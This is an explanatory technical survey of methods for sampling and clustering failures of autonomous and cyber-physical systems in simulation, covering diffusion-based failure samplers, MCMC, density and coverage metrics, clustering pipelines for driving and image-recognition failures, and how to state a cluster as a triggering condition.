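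*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) presents DiFS, a method that trains a diffusion model to directly generate disturbances that cause failures. A diffusion model is the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to each example in small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to undo the steps. The trained network can then turn fresh noise into a new example that resembles the originals.

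In DiFS the examples are disturbance sequences, such as the sensor errors over a whole run, and each carries the robustness score of the run it caused. The network receives this score as an extra input, so the tester can ask for a sequence with a chosen robustness. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of sequences from p(x), simulate them, and score their robustness.
2. Set a threshold that the worst fraction α of the batch falls below. The study used an α of 0.5 for most systems and 0.3 for the hardest.
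3. Train the diffusion model on the batch.
4. Ask the model for new sequences, with requested scores spread evenly between the threshold and the level that counts as failure. Simulate and score them.
5. Lower the threshold to match the worst fraction α of the new batch, and add the batch to the stored data.
6. Retrain the model on all stored sequences that scored no higher than the previous threshold.
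7. Repeat from step 4 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

Asking only for failures from the start would work poorly because the first batch may contain none for the model to learn from. The intermediate requests move the model toward failures in stages. On a simple test problem, DiFS needed four rounds on average with the robustness input and eight without it.

The algorithm draws its first batch from p(x) and later batches from the model itself, with no step that corrects the proportions. If the model produces too many glare failures in one round, the next round trains on the excess. The final proportions are therefore accurate only if the model fits well in every round.

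### Density and coverage

Delecki and colleagues judge a sampler by its failure rate, density and coverage. The failure rate is the share of the sampler's sequences that cause a failure. Density and coverage compare the sampler's failures with a reference set from plain Monte Carlo simulation. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) introduced density and coverage in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* because they wanted measures that a few outliers would not distort.

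Each of the N reference failures gets a neighbourhood, a ball that reaches as far as its k-th nearest reference failure. For M generated failures, *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2024) gives formulas that amount to the following:

density = (1 / (k × M)) × Σ (number of neighbourhoods that contain generated failure j), summed over j = 1 to M

coverage = (number of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure) / N

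Suppose five reference failures lie at 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 on a line, and k is 1. Every neighbourhood then extends one unit to each side. A collapsed sampler returns 1.5, 1.6, 2.4 and 2.5. Each of these points lies in two neighbourhoods, so the density is 8 / 4 = 2.0. Together they reach only three of the five neighbourhoods, so the coverage is 0.6. A sampler that returns 1.5, 2.5, 5 and 8.5 has a lower density of 1.5, because 5 lies outside every neighbourhood, but its coverage is 1.0. Only coverage penalises mode collapse, because density measures how typical the generated failures are.

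Neither density nor coverage is a good test of proportions. Suppose a sampler returns 500 glare and 500 rain failures when the correct numbers are 800 and 200, but is accurate within each group. If the groups are far apart, k is 5 and the reference set has 1,000 failures, the sampler's expected density is 1.0, the same as a perfect sampler's. Its expected coverage is about 0.93, compared with 0.97 for a perfect sampler. A tester who wants relative frequencies has to compare each group's share of the sampled failures with its share of the reference set.

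Later studies found other weaknesses in the density metric. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) tested it on two identical distributions and found a large bias with 10,000 samples or fewer. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) shows that outliers in the reference set can still inflate density.

### The DiFS benchmark

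The benchmark has five problems. In the simplest, two numbers are drawn from a bell curve, and there are two separate failure regions, where the second number is at least 3 and the first is either at least 3 or at most −3. In the others, the sampler disturbs the torque on a balancing pendulum, a car's observations of another vehicle at an intersection, a lunar lander's observations of its position and tilt, or the sensor readings of an F-16's ground-avoidance system. The F-16 problem has six readings at each of 200 time steps, so each sequence of disturbances contains 1,200 numbers.

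The experiments compared DiFS with AST and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution, here a mixture of two bell curves, to the worst samples and draws the next batch from it. Each method had the same budget of 50,000 or 100,000 simulations and ran with five random seeds. The table gives the average coverage, with the failure rate in brackets.

| Problem | Numbers per sequence | DiFS | Cross-entropy | AST |
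|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 2 | 0.98 (90%) | 0.26 (18%) | 0.11 (87%) |
| Pendulum | 100 | 0.90 (80%) | 0.47 (60%) | 0.12 (34%) |
| Intersection | 96 | 0.88 (57%) | 0.06 (88%) | 0.05 (85%) |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 0.88 (67%) | No failures (0%) | 0.03 (91%) |
| F-16 | 1,200 | 0.98 (69%) | 0.34 (42%) | 0.002 (41%) |

DiFS also had the highest density on every problem, from 0.65 to 1.00. The gap in coverage is large enough to be convincing, even though a second table in the study gives the two-corner result as 0.84. AST's low coverage is expected because it aims for one likely failure. On the lander, AST caused failures more reliably than DiFS did but reached only 3% of the neighbourhoods.

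The benchmark contains little evidence about finding many failure modes. A revised version of the study, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), projected the disturbances onto two dimensions to look for separate groups of failures. Of the four simulated systems, only the pendulum and the lander had separate groups, two each. On the intersection and the F-16, high coverage means that DiFS reproduced the spread of a single group.

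The revised version also reports that the lander fails about once in 1.8 million runs, so collecting 1,000 reference failures took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. DiFS used 100,000 simulations, but calculating its coverage required the reference failures. A tester whose simulator is too slow to collect them would have to trust the sampler without this check.

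### Diffusion models at a four-way intersection

DiFS assumes that every run starts from the same state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction by also giving the model the starting positions and velocities. In the paper's simulation, a car enters a four-way intersection from the south while a second vehicle, the intruder, arrives from any of the four roads. The car sees the intruder through a noisy sensor, and the model generates the noise in position and velocity at 23 time steps. Both vehicles follow a simple rule for speed, so the system under test is much less complex than a commercial driving stack.

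They trained one model for each road the intruder could come from, with an α of 0.1, and compared these models with the cross-entropy method. To collect reference failures, they ran about 771 million random simulations on a computer cluster over three weeks.

| Intruder from | Failures in random simulation | Failure rate, diffusion | Failure rate, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
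|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 688,000 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | None |
| North | 1 in 1,320 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 1 in 46,200 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 1 in 10,800 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The diffusion model had better coverage than the cross-entropy method on every road. Its density was 0.87 to 0.96, compared with 0.64 to 0.77 for the cross-entropy method where that method found failures. For intruders from the west, more than half of the reference failures had no generated failure nearby, although Wang and colleagues describe the model's coverage as high throughout. The cross-entropy method is also a weak baseline here, because it assumes a bell-shaped failure distribution. The study did not include AST.

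The model's advantage over random simulation varied with the direction the intruder came from. For intruders from the south, it produced failures about 147,000 times as often as random simulation. For intruders from the north, it produced them only about six times as often, after 90 hours of training on one graphics processor. Collecting 1,000 failures with intruders from the north would take about 210,000 runs generated by the model or 1.3 million random ones, so random simulation could be simpler if the simulator is fast.

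### Markov chain Monte Carlo and its stuck chains

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is an older method that samples a distribution by walking through it at random. In its basic form, the walk starts at a failing x, and each step proposes x′, a small random change to the current x. If x′ is at least as probable as x under the failure distribution, the walk moves there. If not, it moves with probability p(x′ | failure) / p(x | failure) and otherwise stays where it is. P(failure) cancels in this ratio, so the tester does not need to know how often the system fails. As the walk gets longer, the share of time it spends in each region approaches that region's probability under the failure distribution.

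A safe x′ has a probability of zero, so the walk never enters the safe space between two failure regions. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) illustrates the problem with a single number that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system fails if the number is above 5 or below −5. The two regions are equally probable, but a walk in one of them has to jump at least ten units to reach the other. If its steps have a standard deviation of 1, the chance of such a jump is less than 1 in 10²³ per step. Longer steps would cross more often, but the algorithm would reject most of them because they would land in the safe gap or too far out.

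To fix this, they ran many chains from different starting points, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows the slope of the probability to take longer steps. This requires a simulator that can calculate slopes and a smoothed boundary between safe runs and failures, which lets some near misses into the sample. In a test with a car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk, 78% of the samples from 20 chains were failures, compared with 0.05% for plain Monte Carlo. The chains found failures caused by sensor noise and failures in which the pedestrian changed course. The two baselines found only the first kind.

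Running many chains restores variety but not the correct proportions. If 10 of 20 chains start in glare and 10 in distant rain, and none can move between the two, the starting points determine the counts. The pooled sample then contains equal numbers of each, although the correct split is 80 to 20.

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, add tempering to parallel chains. They sample uncontrolled conditions y, such as wind, from a distribution proportional to p(y) × e^(λJ), where J is the cost of the resulting run. When λ is 0, this is the operating distribution, in which chains can move freely. Tempering raises λ in stages towards 1, so that the chains spread out before high-cost regions start to trap them. Dawson and Fan found that tempering was not always necessary.

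One study compared its MCMC sampler with two methods that optimise a system's design against a set of test conditions, one using random conditions and the other using gradient descent to find bad ones. It then tested each improved design on 100,000 random conditions. For a formation of drones in wind and for a power grid, the designs from the other two methods appeared to handle every predicted failure, but the random tests still produced a long tail of bad outcomes. The conditions sampled by MCMC accurately predicted the worst performance.

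However, the factor e^J means that their samples do not follow the failure distribution. If J is 2 units higher for a rain failure than for a glare failure, the rain failure's relative weight is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and the 80 to 20 split between glare and rain becomes about 35 to 65. Such a sample is useful for finding failures that are likely and have a high J, but an engineer can't read failure frequencies from it.

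### What the frequencies depend on

If the sampler is faithful, the tester can multiply each failure type's share by P(failure) to get its rate. For example, if glare causes 80% of failures and the system fails in 1% of situations, glare causes a failure in 0.8% of situations. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* estimates P(failure) with importance sampling, which oversamples dangerous disturbances and weights each one to correct for the oversampling. A safety analysis can use these rates directly, unlike a count of filled grid cells.

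But the rates are only as accurate as the assumed operating distribution. If the tester takes p(x) from a fleet that drives mostly around midday, glare might account for 0.2% of situations instead of 0.8%, and the same sampler would return equal numbers of glare and rain failures. The rates are even more sensitive to the assumed sensor noise. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than assumed, a failure that begins at 3 assumed standard deviations is about 5 times as common as the sampler indicates, and one that begins at 5 is about 54 times as common. The error therefore changes the ranking of failures as well as their total rate.

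The published experiments mostly use noise models chosen for convenience. Wang and colleagues chose a noise level that would make failures reasonably frequent, so their failure rates apply to the simulation and not to a real car. On the lunar lander, the two groups of failures that DiFS found correspond to nearly constant errors in the observed position and tilt. A badly calibrated sensor routinely produces such errors, but independent noise at each step almost never does, so the sampler can find these failures and still greatly underestimate how often they occur.

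Computing time is the next obstacle. At one minute per simulation, the 100,000 runs that DiFS used on its harder problems would take 69 days on one machine. Fewer runs give less reliable proportions, and the share of runs that fail can be low. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 3.1% for a commercial truck planner, with an assumed upper limit on sensor noise.

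Even a perfect sampler draws few samples of rare failures, however severe they are. In the pedestrian example, five samples miss distant rain 33% of the time, and a 95% chance of including it takes 14. A failure mode that accounts for 1% of failures takes 299 samples for the same chance, and one that accounts for 0.1% takes almost 3,000. If that last mode kills people while the others only damage bumpers, it may deserve to be fixed first.

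The intersection study shows the same imbalance. If intruders came equally often from each road, those from the north would cause 87% of the failures and those from the south 0.2%. In a follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first trained one model for all four roads. Northern failures soon dominated its training data, and it missed the rest. They then trained a separate model for each road, which lets the tester generate as many failures as needed for each. The tester can then weight each road's failures by how often they occur, but only because the division into roads was known before the sampling began.

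## Clustering the failures after the search

Without a division known in advance, such as the four roads at the intersection, a tester with a few hundred failures has to look for groups in the failures themselves. Clustering algorithms put similar failures together, which gives the tester a shorter list to inspect. How well that list matches the causes depends on choices made at every step of the process, which usually runs as follows:

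1. Describe each failure with a descriptor, such as its test parameters or its sequence of events.
2. If the descriptor is long, reduce it to a few numbers.
3. Run a clustering algorithm.
4. Choose the number of clusters, or a setting that determines it.
5. Inspect a few failures from each cluster and work out what they have in common.

### From descriptors to clusters

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to shorten a descriptor. It replaces the original numbers with a few weighted sums, called components. The first component is the direction in which the failures differ most, and each later one is the direction in which they differ most at right angles to all the earlier ones. For the pedestrian failures F1 to F5, a single component keeps more than 97% of the variance, because nearly all the variation is between the four glare failures and the rain failure. But PCA keeps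 whatever varies most, which may not matter to the system. For example, if the descriptor included the positions of parked cars, the components would partly reflect those positions.

Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) links each failure to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the failures in a space of few dimensions so that linked ones stay close together. The resulting groups are often compact and well separated, but UMAP distorts how densely the failures were packed.

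K-means, the best-known clustering algorithm, requires the tester to choose the number of clusters, k. It places k centres, assigns each failure to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its failures, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It is designed to minimise the sum of squared distances between failures and their centres, so it works best on round clusters of similar size. The table shows the best solution for F1 to F5 at each k, using scaled parameters.

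| k | Clusters | Sum of squares | Silhouette index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 to F5 together | 0.825 | Undefined |
| 2 | F1 to F4; F5 | 0.022 | 0.71 |
| 3 | F1 to F3; F4; F5 | 0.008 | 0.24 |
| 4 | F1 and F2; F3; F4; F5 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 5 | Each failure alone | 0 | Undefined |

Setting k to 1 merges glare with distant rain. Setting it to 3 splits glare, because F4 is the only failure in dry weather. The sum of squares falls whenever k rises, so the tester can't choose k by minimising it. The knee-point method picks the k at which the curve bends most sharply, which is 2 here. The silhouette index compares each failure's average distance to the rest of its cluster (a) with its average distance to the nearest other cluster (b). Each failure scores (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, or 0 if it is alone in its cluster, and the index is the average score. This average is also highest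 at k = 2.

When the tester adds the sixth failure, which is also due to glare, both methods still choose k = 2, but k-means now pairs it with F5, the rain failure. This wrong division has a lower sum of squares than the correct one (0.17 compared with 0.63), so a better optimiser would not help. The silhouette index is also higher for the wrong pair (0.72) than for leaving the two failures in separate clusters (0.58). These measures show how compact the clusters are in the chosen descriptor, not whether their members share a cause.

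Hierarchical clustering starts with each failure in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. If the distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members, F1 to F5 merge at distances of 0.04, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.93. The tester can stop before the jump to 0.93, which leaves two clusters. The method assumes that small groups nest inside larger ones, and it never undoes a merge. With the closest-member rule, a chain of intermediate failures can join two groups that are otherwise far apart.

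Density-based methods look for crowded areas, of any shape, surrounded by sparse ones. DBSCAN, which scenoRITA also uses, needs a radius and a minimum number of failures. A failure is a core point if at least that many failures, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other failures within the radius of a core point, and DBSCAN labels everything else as noise. With a radius of 0.15 and a minimum of three, F1 to F4 form a cluster and the only rain failure becomes noise. HDBSCAN tries many radii and keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range, which helps when some groups are denser than others.

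Graph-based methods link each failure to its nearest neighbours and look for communities, which are groups with more internal links than chance would produce. Modularity measures this excess, and the Leiden algorithm searches for a division with high modularity. Every failure ends up in some community. If each of F1 to F5 links to its two nearest neighbours, with a weight of 1 / (1 + distance), F5 links to F2 and F3 even though it is far from both. The division with the highest modularity then groups F5 with F3, which is a glare failure. Five failures are too few for this method, but the same problem occurs in a larger set when a rare failure has no neighbours of its own kind.

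The final step, inspection, can also miss faults. In *Failure clustering without coverage*, Golagha, Lehnhoff and colleagues (2019) clustered 8,743 failing tests at a carmaker. The tests ran real control hardware in simulated surroundings, and the failures came from 1,531 faults. By inspecting only one representative of each cluster, testers could cut analysis time by more than 60% and still find more than 80% of the faults, but they could miss as many as 300.

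### Grouping driving failures by their events

*Dynasto* describes a complete pipeline for driving failures. Its experiments tested two learned controllers on a two-lane road with one adversarial vehicle in HighwayEnv, a two-dimensional simulator. The adversary could change lanes, speed up, slow down or continue as before.

Rules in temporal logic first remove collisions for which the adversary was to blame. A collision is invalid if, at any time before it, the adversary did one of the following:

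- cut in without leaving a safe distance
- braked ahead of the car, in the same lane, without a safe distance between them
- accelerated behind the car in the same lane

Let v be the speed of the following vehicle and u the speed of the leading one, in metres per second. With the study's settings, which are braking at 5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a minimum gap of 5 metres, the safe distance in metres is:

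(v² − u²) / 10 + 0.2 × v + 5

A car at 25 m/s behind an adversary at 20 m/s needs a gap of 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres. A collision is invalid if the adversary cuts in 30 metres ahead, but counts as the car's failure if the adversary cuts in 35 metres ahead and breaks no other rule.

These rules can keep a rear-end collision that scenoRITA would ignore, such as one in which the tested car cut in too closely. They can also remove real failures, because the adversary's action may not have led to the collision. If the adversary briefly accelerated behind the tested car early in the run, the rules would discard a later, unrelated failure.

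The tool then removes near-duplicates by comparing relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before the collision. Small changes in movement affect these numbers even when the interaction is the same, so the clustering uses a sequence of events instead. Each step gets a code, such as 6 when the adversary cuts in ahead, 7 when it slows down in the same lane, and 0 when nothing notable happens. The sequence 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999 represents a cut-in, then braking, then a collision.

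The distance between two sequences is their edit distance, which ignores the numerical size of the codes but counts an uneventful step as much as an event. Adding three zeros before the cut-in gives a distance of 3 from the original sequence. Replacing both 7s with 0s, so that the adversary never brakes, gives a distance of 2. The run without braking is therefore closer to the original than the run with the same events three steps later.

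The tool links each failure to its nearest neighbours, then groups them with the Leiden algorithm. *Dynasto* gives two reasons for preferring this algorithm to DBSCAN: density-based methods often leave many outliers to inspect by hand, and their results can be very sensitive to the settings. The researchers chose the number of neighbours and the distance measure using about 100 labelled scenarios in seven clusters. Because these labels guided the tuning, agreement with them is not independent evidence that the final clusters are right.

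For each controller, the pipeline grouped about 200 distinct failures into about 12 clusters. The researchers watched videos of representative clusters and found recognisable weaknesses. In some clusters, the car failed to brake for a slowing vehicle. In others, it moved into a vehicle beside it, cut in too closely, or copied the adversary's lane change and hit it. Only one of the controllers moved to avoid the adversary and then changed lanes into it.

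Twelve clusters are much easier to review than 200 failures, but they group failures by pattern of interaction, which may not match the underlying faults. Several of the clusters the researchers described involve changing lanes with too little room. A controller that takes too little account of vehicles beside it could cause all of these failures, which would still be in different clusters because different events led up to each collision. Conversely, the car could fail to brake because it misjudged either the distance or the other vehicle's speed. The events would be identical, so failures from these two faults could end up in the same cluster.

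### Three clusters of truck failures

Warner and colleagues clustered the failures of a planner for commercial self-driving trucks. In their highway scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The assumed noise grows with distance. Its standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the vehicle, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres.

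They compared plain Monte Carlo simulation with AST and with DiFS, the diffusion-based sampler, after training AST and DiFS for 1,000 runs each. The log-likelihood in the table is summed over each run, so a value closer to zero means the noise was more likely.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Share ending in collision | Average log-likelihood of collisions | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
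| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | None found | None found |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

A simple driver model collided in 40.1% of Monte Carlo runs, so the commercial planner, which had no collisions in 2,000 runs, was far more robust. Its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. AST found collisions with much less computation than DiFS, but the noise in those collisions was much less likely. Warner and colleagues judged four of the nine DiFS collisions unavoidable because avoiding them would have required braking at more than 7 m/s². They did not report how many of the AST failures, which are the ones they clustered, were unavoidable.

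They took 300 failures from the trained AST policy, applied PCA to the noise sequences, and ran k-means on the result, which gave three clusters. They then converted each cluster back into a noise sequence:

reconstructed noise = μ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

Here μ is the average noise over all the failures, v₁ and v₂ are the components, and z₁ and z₂ are the cluster's coordinates along them. Warner and colleagues call these reconstructed sequences "eigenfailures". When they replayed the eigenfailures in simulation, the truck collided in every scenario they tried.

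It is doubtful that the three clusters represent three different causes. All 300 failures came from one policy trained on one scenario, and Warner and colleagues describe AST as prone to mode collapse. K-means returns three clusters whenever k is 3, and the study does not compare other values of k. The first three components also explained only 40% of the variance, so they leave out much of the difference between failures.

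In the reconstructed noise, a collision required a leftward shift in the other vehicle's perceived position, but AST also added an unnecessary shift to the right beforehand. K-means weights both shifts equally, so it could split one failure into two clusters that share the same leftward shift and differ only in the noise before it. A tester could check by setting the earlier noise to zero. If the remaining noise looks alike in both clusters and still causes collisions, the clusters should be merged.

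The replay shows that the average noise of a cluster is enough to cause a collision in this simulator, while 2,000 random noise sequences caused none. The average also makes a failure easier to study, because an engineer can work with one smooth sequence instead of a hundred noisy ones.

But the replay does not test the division into three groups. Every reconstructed sequence contains μ, the average of all 300 failures. If μ alone makes the truck collide, the three sequences may cause collisions just because they contain it, and the average of any hundred failures chosen at random might do the same. Replaying μ and a few of these random averages would test this. A collision also does not show which part of the planner responded wrongly, or whether any planner could have coped with the false position.

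### Clustering images by what a network computes

Much of the work on clustering failures comes from image recognition, where one network can misclassify thousands of test images. The best-known methods date from 2020 to 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest, although newer studies still use parts of them.

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced HUDD, which clusters the images on which a deep neural network (DNN) fails. For each failing image, HUDD works backwards from the network's output to calculate how much each neuron contributed to it. The resulting table of relevance scores is called a heatmap. For each layer of the network, HUDD measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps, applies hierarchical clustering, and selects the number of clusters by the knee-point method.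 It then keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. The reasoning is that images that mislead the network in the same way should have similar heatmaps, even if their backgrounds differ.

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on networks that monitor drivers. To check the clusters against plausible causes, they used simulated images and listed parameter values likely to cause mistakes, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes. A cluster passed if one of these parameters had at least 50% less variance in its images than in the full set, and if the parameter's average in the cluster was close to a listed value. 13 of 15 clusters passed for gaze direction and 15 of 17 for head pose, but only 8 of 14 for detecting closed eyes.

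This test is fairly easy to pass. The borders between gaze classes are 45 degrees apart, and an average counts as close to a border if it is within a quarter of that distance, or about 11 degrees, on either side. Half of all gaze angles meet this condition, so a cluster of images with similar gaze angles would have an even chance of passing on that parameter alone, whatever had caused the mistakes.

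HUDD also needs access to the network's internals. SAFE, which Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, needs only the failing images. It passes each one through VGG-16, a separate network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and takes 512 numbers from one of VGG-16's last layers. PCA reduces these to 256, and DBSCAN forms the clusters. SAFE therefore groups images by the features VGG-16 extracts, which may differ from the features that caused the network under test to fail.

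Even so, SAFE did at least as well as HUDD on the same kind of test. The table gives SAFE's median over ten trained versions of each network.

| Network | Clusters matching a plausible cause, SAFE | HUDD | Listed values covered by a cluster, SAFE | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 86% | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Closed eyes | 100% | 57% | 64% | 50% |
| Head pose | 90% | 88% | 80% | 60% |

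SAFE was also much faster. For the gaze network, extracting features took about three minutes, compared with 65 minutes for HUDD's heatmaps.

Attaoui and colleagues also studied how many images a person needs to see to recognize what a cluster has in common. They showed 19 doctoral students random images from SAFE's clusters and asked what the images shared. The students answered correctly 89% of the time with 5 images, 84% with 10 and 74% with 15. These differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that seeing more images helped. The students chose from a list of possible answers, which is easier than noticing an unexpected common feature without suggestions, as an engineer must.

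### The comparison of 99 pipelines

In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) combined 11 ways of extracting features with three options for dimension reduction (none, PCA or UMAP) and three clustering algorithms (k-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN). To obtain failures with known causes, they took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed. These changes included blur, darkness, noise, a face mask and a hand in front of the face. Across six networks, this gave 29 combinations of network and injected cause.

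They judged the clusters by two measures:

- **Purity** is the largest share of a cluster's images that have the same injected cause.
- **Coverage** is the share of injected causes for which some cluster consists of at least 90% images with that cause.

In the pedestrian example, putting all five failures in one cluster gives a purity of 80% and a coverage of zero, since neither cause makes up 90% of the cluster. Setting k to 3 gives 100% for both measures, even though it splits the glare failures between two clusters. Putting every image in its own cluster would also give 100% for both, so the study reports the number of clusters per covered cause as well.

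| Features and method | Average purity | Causes covered (of 29) | Clusters | Clusters per covered cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, k-means | 93.2% | 17 | 19 | 1.1 |
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 174 | 6.2 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 161 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-50, HDBSCAN | 93.8% | 24 | 284 | 11.8 |

Inception-V3 and ResNet-50, like VGG-16, are networks trained on everyday photographs. K-means produced few redundant clusters but missed 12 of the 29 causes. UMAP with DBSCAN found nearly all of them but produced about six clusters for each. Attaoui and colleagues recommend the VGG-16 version of this pipeline because an engineer can review redundant clusters quickly but can't recover a missed cause. This is reasonable for safety analysis, but it means engineers can't use the number of clusters as a count of faults.

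Training the feature extractor further on the system's own test images made the clusters worse. Those images did not contain the injected causes, and the researchers think the extractor lost general features that could have distinguished those causes. Heatmaps also worked less well than features from pretrained networks. A blurred image with a shadow on the mouth and another with a shadow on the eyes can have different heatmaps, even though blur caused both failures.

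Injected causes have a known answer, but they favour methods based on appearance. A general-purpose network can easily distinguish blur, darkness and masks, but these changes may not correspond to different weaknesses in the system. If a network fails on both blurred and noisy images because it relies on fine edges, one repair might fix both. On three networks, the researchers also tested failures they had not injected, such as gaze angles near a class border. The purity of the recommended pipeline dropped to 87%, although at least one cluster still captured each listed condition.

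### Newer methods for images

*CAFD* (2026) still uses the older approach to estimate how many distinct faults a set of failing images represents. It extracts features with VGG-16, reduces their dimensions and clusters them with HDBSCAN. It relies on earlier manual checks that found that images in the same cluster shared a root cause. A person looking at the images can confirm that they share a feature, but not that the feature misled the network.

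Object detectors need a different descriptor, because a descriptor of the whole image may capture little about one missed object. *VISLIX* (2025) combines features of the object with features of its surroundings before running HDBSCAN. In one example, the surroundings showed that a group of barrels was in a motorcycle sidecar, which probably explained the error. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes methods that cluster images first and describe the groups later from methods that label visual attributes first and group images by those labels.

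In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that both approaches can miss errors that depend on relationships, such as one object partly hiding another. Their method starts with a possible explanation, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and uses a model that handles images and text to score how well each object fits it. The method keeps the explanation if errors become more common as the score rises. Because the test includes objects that the detector handled correctly, it can reject a feature that is common among failures only because it is common everywhere.

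To evaluate the method, three researchers defined 42 groups of real detection and segmentation errors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching images to them. On the detection groups, an average of 73% of the ten highest-ranked objects were correct, compared with 63% for the best alternative. The default test accepts an explanation if the error rate rises steeply enough in any window of objects with similar scores, even one with only about five objects. For example, if five objects have scores from 0.90 to 0.94 and only the highest-scoring one is an error, the slope is 20, far above the threshold of 0.2. Zhang and colleagues also offer a stricter version that uses rank correlation and requires statistical significance.

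### Checking the clusters

Extra simulations can reveal many clustering errors that distances alone cannot. If one cause may have been split across two clusters, the tester can pick a failure from each and run tests on the line between them. In the pedestrian example, every test between F1 and the sixth failure has the sun at 8 degrees or lower, so all of them fail, which suggests that the two failures belong together although they are 0.88 apart. A quarter of the way from the sixth failure to F5, the sun is at 18.5 degrees, the pedestrian is 55.5 metres away and the rain is 0.65. The detector passes this test, which suggests two separate failure regions, although the two failures are only 0.55 apart.

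Neither result is conclusive. A curved failure region can have passing tests on the straight line between two of its failures. Two causes can also overlap, as glare and distant rain do, and a line through the overlap would contain only failures even though the cause changes.

To find out whether a cluster has merged two causes, the tester can make the same change to every member and see which ones pass. K-means paired F5 with the sixth failure. Setting the sun to 45 degrees in both makes the sixth pass but not F5, so the pair should be separated. The members farthest from the cluster's centre are the best to check first, since one near the middle is the least likely to reveal a mixture. If the tester can't change the scene, a record of which component erred first can help.

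Density-based methods need particular care when failures are rare. Attaoui and colleagues varied how often each injected cause appeared and called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of the failing images. Their recommended pipeline covered all the frequent causes but only 85% of the infrequent ones. K-means on VGG-16 features covered 86% of the frequent causes and 51% of the infrequent ones. No pipeline did well when a cause accounted for less than 5% of the images.

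*VISLIX* excludes isolated failures as noise, which is sensible when looking for systematic errors in a fixed set of images. In a simulator, the tester can check whether an isolated failure is a one-off by running small variations of it. Every test fails in the region around F5 where the sun moves by up to 5 degrees, the distance by up to 5 metres and the rain by up to 0.05. These failures also give DBSCAN enough neighbours to form a rain cluster. If most variations pass, the failure may depend on a narrow combination of conditions or on randomness in the simulator. Repeating the original test can help distinguish the two.

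Clustering can also group failures by background. If a search tested one junction more than any other, clustering on image features may group the failures by the buildings there, even if the buildings have no effect on the detector. To check, the tester can move the same pedestrian, light and weather to another junction and rerun the test. If the detector still fails, the original background is not necessary for the failure. This is impossible with recorded images, but the tester can compare how often a background feature appears in failing and passing images. Suppose 60 of 100 failures show a brick wall. If the wall also appears in 60% of the passing images, its presence doesn't help explain the failures. If it appears in only 5% of them, a controlled test is worthwhile, because the images with brick walls may also have been taken at a particular time of day, which could be the real cause.

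## Stating a cluster as a triggering condition

The doubt about the brick wall applies to anything else the members of a cluster share. To turn a cluster into a triggering condition, the tester has to find which circumstances make the system fail and describe them so that other engineers can recognise them on the road.

### What a usable statement contains

A safety analysis needs the statement to have the following parts:

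- Terms that someone can observe in the world. "Sun below 10 degrees" qualifies, because anyone can calculate the sun's elevation from the time, date and place. "Rain above 0.7" does not, because 0.7 is a simulator setting that the tester must first convert to millimetres per hour. "Low detector confidence" describes the failure itself.
- A boundary. Without one, engineers cannot tell whether 12 degrees counts as a low sun.
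- Passing cases just outside the boundary. Otherwise, the boundary may only mark where the search stopped looking.
- An estimate of how often the condition occurs in operation.

For glare in the pedestrian example, the statement could read: "The detector misses a pedestrian 10 to 60 metres ahead when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon. With the sun at 10.4 degrees and the scene otherwise unchanged, it detects the pedestrian. Low sun occurs in 0.8% of driving situations."

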